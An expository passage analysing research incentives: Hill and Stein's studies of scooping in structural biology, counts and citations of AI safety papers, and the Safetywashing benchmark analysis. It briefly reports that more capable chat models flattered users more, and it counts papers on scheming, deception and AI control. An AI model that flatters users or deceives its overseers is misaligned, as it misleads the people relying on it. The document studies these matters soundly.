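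Most of the penalty for being scooped comes from editors and reviewers. When both papers reached ranked journals, the scooped paper received 16% fewer citations, but the gap was only 4% between papers in the same journal. The most prestigious journals rarely accepted a paper submitted after its rival had come out. Of the scooped papers in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90% were already under review on the day the rival's structure came out. One publisher would share its review dates only anonymously, because it didn't want public evidence that it published scooped papers.

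The penalty grew with delay. Losing teams whose structures came out within a month of the winner's had no citation penalty, while those whose structures came out eight months later lost about half their citations. Some of this may be because weaker projects take longer to finish. The pattern still matters for replication, because a scooped team is in effect an accidental replicator. Deliberate replicators start only after the original paper is out, often years later, so most of them can probably expect far less than a 44% share of the citations.

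Over the following five years, scooped scientists were about 6% less likely than winners to upload another structure and 2% less likely to publish anything in the life sciences. Novices, those who had first published no more than seven years earlier, were 12% less likely to publish again. Scooped scientists who stayed published about as many papers as before, but their later work received 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer for novices. Some of these gaps may come from differences between winners and losers that the records don't capture, and after ten years the effects were smaller and too imprecise to be sure of.

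Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their X-ray data but hadn't yet uploaded a structure when a rival's came out. Those that carried on typically changed the paper. They took 1.4 years longer than teams beaten at the last minute, added more structures, and more often put words like "function" or "mechanism" in the title in place of "structure". Many also used the winner's structure to help solve their own. So scientists who had the data to check a new result independently tended to write a paper that no longer looked like a check. Their papers still received 28% fewer citations than the winner's.

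### Famous and unknown laboratories

The 56–44 split is an average, and the winner's share varied widely with the two teams' reputations. Hill and Stein classed teams as high or low reputation by how many citations their records predicted. When the two teams had similar standing, the winner took about 55% of the citations. A high-reputation team that beat a low-reputation one took 65%, while a low-reputation team that beat a high-reputation one took only 46%, less than its rival.

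The famous teams' structures were no better on the archive's quality measures. The most likely explanation is that readers and editors have little time and use a familiar name as a sign of quality. Being first is therefore worth less than the priority rule implies for an unknown researcher when a famous laboratory is pursuing the same result. These citation data give some support to Rubin and Schneider's simulation.

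### What scientists expect second place to cost

In September 2019 Hill and Stein emailed 8,984 structural biologists and asked them to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. They asked how likely a rival was to scoop it before publication, and what would happen to the paper if a rival scooped it in *Science*. Of the 822 who responded, 675 answered the question about citations. The table compares the average answers with data from the archive, both for all projects and for cases close to the imagined one, where a team was beaten early and one of the papers reached a top journal.

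| | Biologists' expectation | All projects | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that a scooped paper gets published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Multiplying the chance of losing the race by the share of citations lost gives a rough expected loss. The biologists in effect expected a rival to reduce a promising paper's citations by about 16%. In the archive, the expected loss is below 1% across all projects and about 1% for the similar cases.

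The gap may be smaller than this suggests. Only 9% of those contacted responded, and people who worry about rivals may have been more likely to respond. Scientists may also consider themselves scooped when a rival publishes something that overlaps with their work in a way the archive doesn't record. But these effects would have to be very large to explain away a gap of more than tenfold.

Beliefs matter because scientists decide what to work on, and how fast, before they know whether they have a rival or who will win. A biologist who believes that the loser gets 41 citations for the winner's 100 will hurry as if that were true. Few scientists see enough races to correct such a belief, and they probably remember one painful loss, their own or a colleague's, better than several papers that came second and did fine.

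Evidence that the real premium for being first is small would therefore not be enough to refute the claim about AI, because researchers who think second place is nearly worthless will still arrange their work around being first. A refutation would also need evidence that machine learning researchers know the premium is small.

### How important projects end up with worse results

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, ask what the race does to the quality of the work. In their model, a scientist with a promising idea decides how much to invest in getting the project started, and then how long to work on it before publishing. Let P be the project's potential, meaning how much credit a perfect version would earn, and let Q(m) be the share of that potential that m months of work achieve. The first team to finish gets a share a of the project's value, the second gets a smaller share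 b, and π is the chance of finishing first. The scientist chooses m to maximize

e⁻ʳᵐ × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b],

where the first term reflects that credit is worth less the later it comes. Working longer raises Q but lowers π. If a and b were equal, rivals would give the scientist no reason to rush. The larger the gap between them, and the likelier a rival, the sooner the scientist stops.

A made-up case shows how much the expected split matters. Suppose a rival is certainly working on the same project. A hurried version would reach 60% of its potential with a 75% chance of finishing first. A careful version would reach 80% with a 25% chance. Ignore the cost of delay. With the split in the archive, 56 to 44, the hurried version earns

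0.6 × (0.75 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 0.44) = 0.32,

and the careful version earns 0.38, so it pays to be careful. With the split that the surveyed biologists expected, about 71 to 29, the hurried version earns 0.36 and the careful one 0.32. The same scientist should now rush.

Unlike the simulation by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, this model includes projects of different value. High-potential projects attract more investment and therefore more rivals, so scientists finish them sooner and do them worse.

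To test this, Hill and Stein measured each structure's potential by predicting its citations from features known before anyone solved it, such as the species, the gene, and the number of earlier papers about the protein. The prediction explains about 18% of the variation in how papers rank by citations, so it is a rough guide. They measured quality by combining three scores, for how sharp the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the scientist had set aside, and how many of the protein chain's angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks all three, which stops authors from inflating them.

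They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. The typical low-potential structure had about a 6% chance of being in a race, and the high-potential ones were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in one. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The timing result is less firm than the quality result because it covers only the period from X-ray data to upload and leaves out growing the crystals, which is often the slowest part.

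Differences in difficulty seem to explain little of the quality gap between more and less important proteins. Adjusting for molecule size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only about 10%. The gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects run by the same senior scientist, so it isn't only due to careless scientists choosing important proteins.

Structures in recorded races were hardly any worse than the rest, which is awkward for the claim that racing lowers quality. The study's explanation is that recorded races are a poor measure of how much scientists fear being beaten. Many hurry because they suspect a rival who never appears in the archive, and others have a rival they never suspected. The study therefore compared human proteins with others, because human proteins have more medical uses and so are more likely to attract rivals. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage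 points more likely to be in a race, and that much extra competition was associated with about two months' less work and quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. This is evidence that competition lowers quality only if human proteins differ in quality because of competition alone. That can't be proved, though human proteins were, if anything, slightly simpler than the others.

### Scientists with less reason to race

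The best evidence that racing is the cause comes from scientists whose jobs depended less on winning. From about 2000, governments funded structural-genomics groups to solve the structures of many proteins, so that the archive would cover the full range of protein shapes. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Ryan Hill says laboratories in the American program worked through lists of proteins "without being encouraged to write lots of papers." Of their structures, 19% appeared in a publication, compared with 83% of those from other laboratories.

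On low-potential proteins, the two kinds of laboratory did work of about the same quality, but a gap opened as potential rose. Ordinary laboratories spent less time on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while structural-genomics groups spent slightly more. From the difference between the two patterns, Hill and Stein estimate that competition leads scientists to finish high-potential structures about four months sooner and lowers the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations, a little over half of the original gap of 0.7.

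They regard 0.4 as a cautious estimate because quality also fell somewhat as potential rose in the structural-genomics groups. Either important proteins are a little harder to work on, in which case 0.4 is right, or these groups also felt some pressure to be first, in which case the true effect is larger.

But the groups differed in more than their attitude to priority. Structural-genomics teams were larger, worked on smaller proteins, and usually didn't have a paper to write. These differences don't bias the comparison if they matter equally for important and unimportant proteins. The comparison would overstate the effect of racing if, for example, structural-genomics groups were quicker to drop an important protein when it proved difficult, while a university laboratory carried on with poor crystals because a student's thesis depended on it.

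These groups also worked on less-studied proteins. An average of 2.2 earlier papers had mentioned each protein they solved, compared with 6.7 for other laboratories, and only 3% of their structures were in races, compared with 8%. So scientists will do neglected work when an employer pays them for it and doesn't expect a stream of publications, which is also the idea behind salaried posts for checking other people's results. But the funders chose that mission, so the data don't show whether the same scientists would have moved to neglected proteins on their own if being first had mattered less in their old jobs.

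### Would scientists in other fields rush too?

To find out whether other fields behave like structural biology, Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment that asked scientists to imagine having preliminary results for a project and randomly varied the details. Among 309 structural biologists, those told that the paper would probably reach a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, against 57% for those told that it would reach a mid-ranking one. In a separate question, respondents told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months on average, against 17 for those told that almost nobody was.

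The scientists also said which checks they would do before submitting. Having a rival lowered an index of six checks by only 3.4%, a small drop compared with the one-third cut in time. The drop was larger, between 5% and 10%, for the two most substantial checks, repeating the key experiments and running additional ones. People may not like to admit that they would skip checks, so the true drop could be bigger. A race therefore removes some replication before publication, even if no one changes fields.

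Researchers in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, answered the same questions, and there were 8,237 respondents in all. In every field, respondents with a rival said they would finish sooner, and in nearly every field they said they would do fewer checks. Structural biologists stood out for how strongly they expected important projects to attract rivals, so competition probably damages important work more in their field than elsewhere. The survey didn't cover machine learning.

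### Later work repairs most of the damage

Poor first answers do less harm if someone improves them later, as usually happens in structural biology. Hill and Stein looked for the best version of each protein in the archive, including later uploads. These later versions closed about 75% of the gap between the quality of the original structures and the quality expected from structural-genomics groups. On average, the first improvement came after 3.1 years and the best version after 4.1.

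The delay matters to people who need detailed structures, such as drug designers. One proposed standard for drug design is a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or finer (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter), and about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories did not meet it.

The repairs also take extra time because they can rarely build on the original. Suppose a scientist could reach 2.5 angstroms in a year but hurries and publishes at 3.0 after six months. Anyone who wants the sharper version has to grow new crystals and start again, which takes another year, so the field spends 18 months on a result it could have had in 12.

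Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971, assuming about $120,000 per structure. Varying the cost per structure widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The lower figures are more believable as a cost of racing, because the upper ones count all of the roughly 55,000 repeated structures. Only about 20,000 of those improved on the original, and scientists had other reasons to make some of the rest.

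These repeats complicate the claim that the priority rule leaves too few people to do replication. Depending on the definition, between 13% and 40% of the archive's X-ray structures repeat an earlier one, and scientists improved the structures of important proteins most, as the models of credit would predict. But a sharper structure is a new product that drug designers and other biologists can use, and anyone can see its quality. Much of the checking needed in AI is different, because confirming that a published score was right gives nobody a better model. Retraining a model to get a higher score resembles improving a structure, and people have good reason to do it.

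### What carries over to AI

According to Hill and Stein, a field behaves like structural biology only if researchers agree in advance on which projects matter, lose something by coming second, and achieve quality more through steady work than lucky breakthroughs. Parts of capability research fit this well. Everyone can see which benchmarks are popular, and a paper gets steadily more reliable as its authors rerun experiments and tune the methods they compare against. Safety research is more mixed. When a safety question is new and few people work on it, researchers face less competition and have less reason to hurry.

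If so, racing reduces researchers' care most in crowded areas, many of which, in AI, are capability topics. Those areas would then need verification work most, even if racing draws nobody away from it.

The size of the penalty is harder to carry over to machine learning. Two teams that solve the same protein structure get the same answer, so either paper can stand in for the other. Two machine learning papers with the same idea usually test it on different models and data, so the second still adds something and the penalty should be smaller. But the penalty for scooped structures came mainly through which journal published the paper. If machine learning conference reviewers mark down papers that resemble a recent preprint, the penalty could be just as large.

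Machine learning teams also tend to find out sooner than structural biologists that they have a rival. Of the structural biologists who answered the survey, 80% said they rarely if ever share findings before publication, so most losers learn of a rival only at the end. Machine learning researchers post preprints as soon as they can, so a team is more likely to see a rival's result halfway through and turn its own paper into something else, as the biologists beaten in mid-project did. When two preprints come out only days apart, there may be no penalty for finishing second.

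Structural biology is a good field for studying priority partly because its scientists have few other reasons to rush. Nobody can patent the shape of a natural protein in the United States, and most of the scientists work at universities. At AI companies, a team may rush an evaluation because a rival is about to publish or because the company is about to release a product, so evidence of rushed evaluations wouldn't show that the priority rule is responsible.

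Most importantly, everyone in these races was doing the same kind of work. The archive records how fast people solved proteins and what happened to those who came second, but nobody in it was choosing between solving a protein and checking someone else's, or between one field and another. Its closest evidence on movement is that novices who lost a race were more likely to stop publishing, but it doesn't show what they did instead. Some may have gone to industry and others to a subject with fewer rivals. This difference matters for AI because safety research gains if a capability researcher who loses a race turns to a less crowded safety question, but not if they take a job building products.

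## Counts and citations of AI safety papers

Counts of published papers can show, at least roughly, whether researchers move from one field to another, which the protein archive couldn't. The average safety paper receives more citations than the average AI paper, and safety's share of the literature is growing. If safety as a topic earned little credit, its papers would be cited less than AI papers in general, and its share would probably stay small or shrink. How strong this evidence is depends on what the counts include.

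### ETO's counts

To count safety articles, ETO staff labeled a sample by hand and kept the keyword rules that were right at least 74% of the time. They used those rules to train a classifier, then ran it on every English-language AI article in ETO's database. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, and the field grew by 312%. Safety was still only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of AI was growing too. The average safety article had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article.

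A year earlier, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, also 2% of AI research. Safety articles averaged 33 citations, and AI articles overall again averaged 16.

ETO's *Research Almanac*, last updated in August 2026, now covers 2019 to 2024. It gives no world total for safety articles, but the 11,829 with an American author make up 21% of them, so the total is about 56,000. The same calculation gives about 1.85 million articles for AI as a whole, so safety's share has risen from 2% to about 3%. Some of that rise may be an artifact of improvements to ETO's underlying database, which *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes.

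AI safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in every country that ETO lists for both. The number of American safety articles rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 35% for all American AI research. In China the figures were 365% and 119%.

### Safety papers at three leading conferences

ETO's database includes journals that few machine learning researchers read and where a paper earns little credit, so the large conferences are a harder test. In 2026 a group of researchers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, by title and abstract, into four classes: safety, truthfulness and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class covers only the risks of advanced models and of models that don't do what people intend. It contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2%.

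| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The three conferences have similar shares, so the missing NeurIPS papers probably don't distort the 2026 percentage much.

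Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest subject, with 657 papers. The next largest are training models to follow people's intentions (457), resistance to inputs designed to fool a model (298), and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its failures (286). These four subjects, together with safeguards and methods for supervising systems whose work is too hard for people to check, account for 89% of the papers.

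Few papers cover other subjects. There are 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities and 34 on scheming and deception. Only nine deal with control, the study of how to get safe work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. Five use model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior. Two are about AI welfare.

Kitcher's argument about chemists implies that subjects with so few papers should attract people who want to be first. Perhaps they do, but the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, and a good deal of safety research appears only there. Salaried researchers at safety organizations need conference papers less than doctoral students do, so the subjects with few counted papers may be those that salaried specialists dominate.

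The same researchers then searched the text of the safety papers for affiliations with, or funding from, a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had such a link, including 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The search missed perhaps 10% of affiliations, far too few to matter here. Dedicated safety organizations publish more each year, but over 800 of the 2026 papers came from people with no visible tie to them.

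This is a problem for the argument that the credit system drives people away from safety. Most of these authors had no funding specifically for safety work. Only 120 papers acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic supporter. The authors presumably wanted what conference authors usually want, and they expected a safety paper to provide it.

Still, a count of accepted papers can't show how reviewers treat safety. Safety's share of accepted papers equals

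(its share of submissions) × (its acceptance rate ÷ the overall acceptance rate).

If 10% of submissions in 2026 had been safety papers, a share of 8.3% among accepted papers would mean that reviewers accepted safety papers only 83% as often as papers in general. A growing share is therefore compatible with some prejudice among reviewers, but less compatible with a prejudice strong enough to keep authors away.

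### Why the shares differ

ETO's 3% and the conferences' 8.3% differ mostly because they cover different years. ETO's figure pools 2019 to 2024, while the conferences' figure is for 2026 alone. In ETO's period, 585 of the 31,566 papers the conferences accepted were about safety, or 1.9%. The gap is therefore weak evidence that elite conferences favor safety papers more than the average journal does.

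The conference share is lower than ETO's for the same period because ETO's definition is broader. It includes bias and explainability, which the conference classification mostly puts in separate classes. The denominators also differ. ETO's 1.85 million articles include nearly 200,000 on medical uses of AI, and few of their authors would consider writing about how to oversee a language model.

A third count, in Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026*, uses keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", a category that adds privacy, fairness and transparency to safety and security. The number of these papers at six conferences rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. But their share of papers at the general machine learning conferences among the six has stayed at around 8% since 2019, because those conferences grew just as fast.

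The broad category stayed flat while the narrow one grew twentyfold. Part of the difference may come from method, since keyword searches and language models don't pick out the same papers. Safety in the narrow sense may also have grown at the expense of neighboring topics. Someone who would have written about explaining image classifiers in 2019 may now write about the internal workings of language models. If that is common, the rising safety share reflects movement among related topics, and much less movement out of capability research than the table suggests.

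### Do safety papers earn more citations?

Safety papers average 28 citations, against 16 for AI papers as a whole, but a few papers collect most of the citations, so the averages alone don't show that working on safety is rewarded. Among American safety articles in ETO's current data, those in the world's most-cited tenth received 68% of the citations. Removing that tenth from each country's figures, for both safety and AI as a whole, would show whether the advantage remains.

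| Country | Safety, all articles | All AI, all articles | Safety, without top tenth | All AI, without top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 17.9 | 10.5 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 | 14.7 | 9.9 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

Safety articles keep their citation advantage in the right-hand columns, which leave out the top tenth of each field. Those columns favor safety somewhat, since an article probably needs more citations to reach the top tenth in safety than in AI, so more well-cited safety articles stay in. Even so, a handful of famous papers can't fully explain the advantage.

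The comparison with AI as a whole is the weaker part, because an average AI article isn't a capability paper from a leading laboratory. It may apply a standard method to crop yields or hospital scans. A researcher choosing between safety and capability work wants to know how the two compare for someone in the same position. The closest data ETO publishes are its figures for individual companies.

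| Company | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of its AI articles | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 7.9% | 199.5 | 168.5 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 7.0% | 99.7 | 104.7 |
| IBM | 241 | 9.0% | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Amazon | 194 | 7.9% | 59.0 | 44.7 |
| Tencent | 162 | 4.8% | 73.6 | 65.6 |
| Alibaba | 125 | 3.4% | 77.9 | 62.3 |
| Meta | 124 | 7.1% | 70.5 | 112.2 |
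| Nvidia | 83 | 5.1% | 61.2 | 102.7 |
| Baidu | 76 | 4.2% | 63.1 | 71.3 |

Here the advantage mostly disappears. Safety articles were cited more than the company's average at four companies and less at five, much less at Meta and Nvidia. These averages rest on few papers (119 of Google's 363 safety articles account for 89% of their citations), so no single company's average is strong evidence. Together, they suggest that much of the worldwide gap between 28 and 16 reflects who writes about safety. Authors at American institutions, who are heavily cited on any topic, account for a larger share of safety research than of AI research overall.

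The field's youth also inflates its average citation count. Every citation a paper receives is a reference in another paper, so if a field's papers cited only each other, the average number of citations received within a six-year window would equal the average number of references its papers give to other papers in the window. Suppose that papers in an old field and a new one each list 30 references. In the old field, half of these go to work from before the window, so its papers average 15 citations. The new field has little older work to cite, so 25 of the references go to papers in the window and its average is 25, although nobody values its papers more. Fast growth lowers the average, since many of a growing field's papers are too recent to have collected citations.

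The decline from 33 citations to 28 between ETO's two early editions is consistent with newcomers crowding into a well-rewarded field, as in Kitcher's model. It is the opposite of what we would expect if safety were being starved of talent. But two data points are weak evidence, particularly when the later set contains so many new articles.

These counts and citations cover papers by topic. They don't show how well replications and audits are rewarded, because a paper on a fashionable subject can still get little credit for checking someone else's result.

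### Separate audiences for safety and ethics

The broad counts also combine people who rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. They kept 6,442 papers. About 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and the rest matched both.

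Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations joined people from the same side. Of the possible safety–ethics pairs, 16.9% could reach each other within five steps of co-authorship, against 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. They also found that 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so it mainly reflects the fact that a few people have very many co-authors.

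An average over both communities could therefore hide a large difference between them, and 28 citations may not be typical of papers on deceptive models. The network doesn't measure how far either community is from capability researchers, which would matter more here. It does fit the view that the field consists largely of occasional contributors, as 78% of the 20,690 authors had only one paper in the collection.

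### Are safety papers capability papers in disguise?

The most damaging objection to the growth figures is that many of the papers may be safety research in name only. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested part of this objection in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the single score that best captured the differences between models. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then measured the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and the ranking by this score, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse.

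For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation with one another of 67.5%. Several benchmarks that researchers treated as measures of safety scored higher than that:

| Benchmark | What researchers used it to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight of AI by people | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 81.2% |
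| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Automated jailbreaks (TAP) | Resistance to attack | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks rose with general capability, so a company could improve them just by training a bigger model. On the others, bigger models did no better or did worse. More capable models, for example, flattered users more and knew more about biological weapons.

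The result can depend on the choice of metric. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a standard measure of calibration, also reflects accuracy. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

Ren and colleagues give three reasons why capability work gets labeled as safety research. People assume that whatever a safety team or a well-known safety researcher publishes is safety research, companies like to appear responsible, and grant applicants describe their work in terms that funders will like.

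If researchers relabel capability work as safety, the safety label must be worth something, which is evidence that researchers don't lose credit for working on safety. But the credit may be going to papers that make models better, in which case safety work without that benefit could still be undervalued. The most famous example supports this second possibility. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for training language models to follow instructions using people's judgments of their answers. The paper counts as alignment research and has about 13,000 citations, and similar research helped make OpenAI's products a success.

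A benchmark's correlation with capability also doesn't show that a given paper is capability work. A researcher can change how a model is trained and measure its truthfulness before and after, which is a fair comparison because the model's size stays the same. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this practice but argue that the norm is weak, and that once a benchmark becomes popular, somebody will raise the score simply by using a more capable model.

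The objection may apply to some subjects more than others. Among the conference papers on safety, 27% are on alignment training and the supervision of more capable systems, where benchmark scores closely tracked capability. Another 34% are on attacks and defenses, where scores on jailbreak tests did not track capability, though scores on older robustness tests did. Interpretability makes up 28%, and Ren and colleagues didn't test it. Relabeling could account for much of the growth in safety papers, but hardly all of it. Even if three-quarters of the 2026 safety papers were capability research and none of the 2019 ones were, the share would still have risen from 0.3% to about 2%.

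The 26 models are now very old by the standards of the field, so the correlations may have changed. Stanford HAI describes more recent studies in which training that improved one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse, and in some of them gains in safety reduced accuracy. Techniques that reduce accuracy are clearly not just capability improvements. In the same report, Stanford HAI notes that almost all leading developers publish their results on capability benchmarks but few do so for responsible-AI benchmarks, so evidently not every company sees its safety scores as good advertising.

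### What AI companies publish

If people avoided safety research because it earned them less credit from other researchers, companies should do relatively more of it than universities, since company staff depend less on citations for their next job. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative-AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, using a language model to pick out those on safety and reliability. A paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

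The gap is in the predicted direction but small, and publications are a poor guide to what companies work on. If a laboratory publishes all 10 of its safety projects but only 20 of its 90 capability projects, a third of its papers are about safety, although safety is a tenth of its research. Companies have a motive to publish selectively in this way, because a capability result may be worth more if rivals don't have it. They also keep some safety research secret. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which may have been deliberate.

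Finke (2026) ran into the same problem in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* He had a language model judge from titles alone whether 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index were about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Readers pointed out that the analysis had missed a separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work, and Finke agreed. Another reader objected that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share, and that none of the three companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable.

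Citations to company papers are highly concentrated. In the data that Strauss and colleagues assembled, the five companies' papers averaged 78 citations and the universities' 22. OpenAI's 64 papers averaged 278, and including the instruction-following paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which the data collection missed, would raise that to about 470. So in generative AI, citations seem to depend a good deal more on which laboratory publishes a paper than on its topic, much as a famous laboratory in structural biology could get more citations than a rival that published first.

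The subjects that companies avoid are the best sign that something other than priority shapes their research. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for high-risk uses and effects of deployed systems, such as medical and financial applications, persuasion, and copyright violations. These came up in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Only six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioral problems such as persuasion and flattery. None studied whether people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them, even though lawsuits over these issues were under way. A researcher who wanted to be first would have had little competition on these subjects. But the companies hold the records of how people use their products and have commercial and legal reasons not to publish them, and outside researchers can't get access.

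## How replication and evaluation papers are rewarded

The models of credit predict that creating a new test is rewarded about as well as any other discovery, while replicating results and maintaining old tests earn little. Most of the evidence on replication comes from other sciences, while the evidence on tests comes from AI.

### How rare published replications are

The best counts of replications come from education and psychology. Inside Higher Ed reported that Matthew Makel and Jonathan Plucker searched the entire run of the top 100 education journals and found that replications made up 0.13% of the articles. A 2012 study had put the figure for psychology at 1.07%.

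Clarke, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The prevalence of direct replication articles in top-ranking psychology journals*, found that 169 of the 84,834 articles published between 2010 and 2021, or 0.2%, offered a close repeat of an earlier study as a main contribution. Of the 88 journals, 54 had published none. Journals with a stated policy of considering replications were almost eight times as likely to publish one. Some of that difference is probably due to which journals choose to adopt such a policy, but it suggests that at least some researchers will write replications if editors will take them.

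*Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* reports that nearly 20% of 1,224 psychology articles from before 2012, sampled without a database search, described a replication of some kind, as an aim, a method or a second look at an earlier finding. Searching a database for the word "replication" misses over 80% of such articles, because the database holds only a few details about each one.

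Both results can be right. Psychologists seem to repeat earlier work fairly often but rarely make the repeat the point of the paper. An experimenter who wants to extend a known effect may have to reproduce it first, and then publishes the extension. The priority rule encourages publishing the extension rather than the repeat, so it may suppress replication papers more than replication itself. But a failed repeat usually ends the project, and readers never hear about it.

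In machine learning, the nearest thing to a count of replications is the turnout at a "reproducibility challenge" that invites people to re-check conference papers. The 2019 challenge drew 173 submissions, while NeurIPS accepted 1,427 papers that year, according to *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), which argues for easier ways to verify results. *CORE-Bench* (2024) counted 44 papers for the 2022 challenge, in a year when the three leading conferences accepted about 5,000. The two editions may not be strictly comparable, but turnout didn't grow with the field. Of the 44 teams, 28 took on papers with all their code and data available, and 10 of those could reproduce the paper only in part.

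### Do findings that fail attract more citations?

Citations could reward careful work even in a field with few replications. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, reported that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated. They took 80 papers from three large projects that had repeated experiments from leading psychology journals, two top economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. They counted a paper as replicated if the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and they collected each paper's Google Scholar citations up to the end of 2019.

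Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers whose findings replicated had 153 fewer citations on average than papers whose findings didn't, or about 16 fewer a year. The gap was largest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and it didn't close after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations to a paper that failed to replicate mentioned the failure. Experts who bet beforehand on which findings would replicate predicted well, and the papers they doubted also had more citations. The researchers suspect that reviewers apply a lower standard to results they find interesting, though they make no causal claim.

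The main critic is the machine learning researcher Edward Raff. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022), he objected that the article reported 80 papers but its data files held 139, and that the analysis lumped together fields with very different citation habits. He also objected that the statistical model assumes the variance of citation counts equals their mean, when in these data the mean is 438 and the variance is 504,639. He re-ran the comparison six ways, and papers that failed to replicate were not cited more in any of them. He then built a model that follows each paper's citations year by year and treats each field separately. He found no relationship between reproducibility and citations in psychology, economics or social science, but in medicine reproducible papers were cited more.

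Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The original study deliberately included only the 80 papers that experts had bet on. The three projects covered 139 studies in total (100 in psychology, 18 in economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*), so Raff probably analyzed 59 psychology papers that the original study had left out. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also gave each project its own baseline and used standard errors that allow for the extra variance.

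Still, a result that disappears when more psychology papers are added isn't safe to generalize. *Revised* (2019), an earlier analysis of 99 papers from the psychology project, also found almost no difference in citations, although its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gap of about a third. In the blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), Carol Ting adds that a replication that misses the significance cut-off doesn't prove the original false. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the replicated effect instead of whether the replication succeeded, the link with citations was only marginally significant.

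Scientific American's *Why Bad Science Is Sometimes More Appealing Than Good Science* objects that replication projects pick splashy papers, which are more likely than most to fail to replicate. The three projects chose papers by fixed rules, but they drew on top journals, so the result may not apply to ordinary journals.

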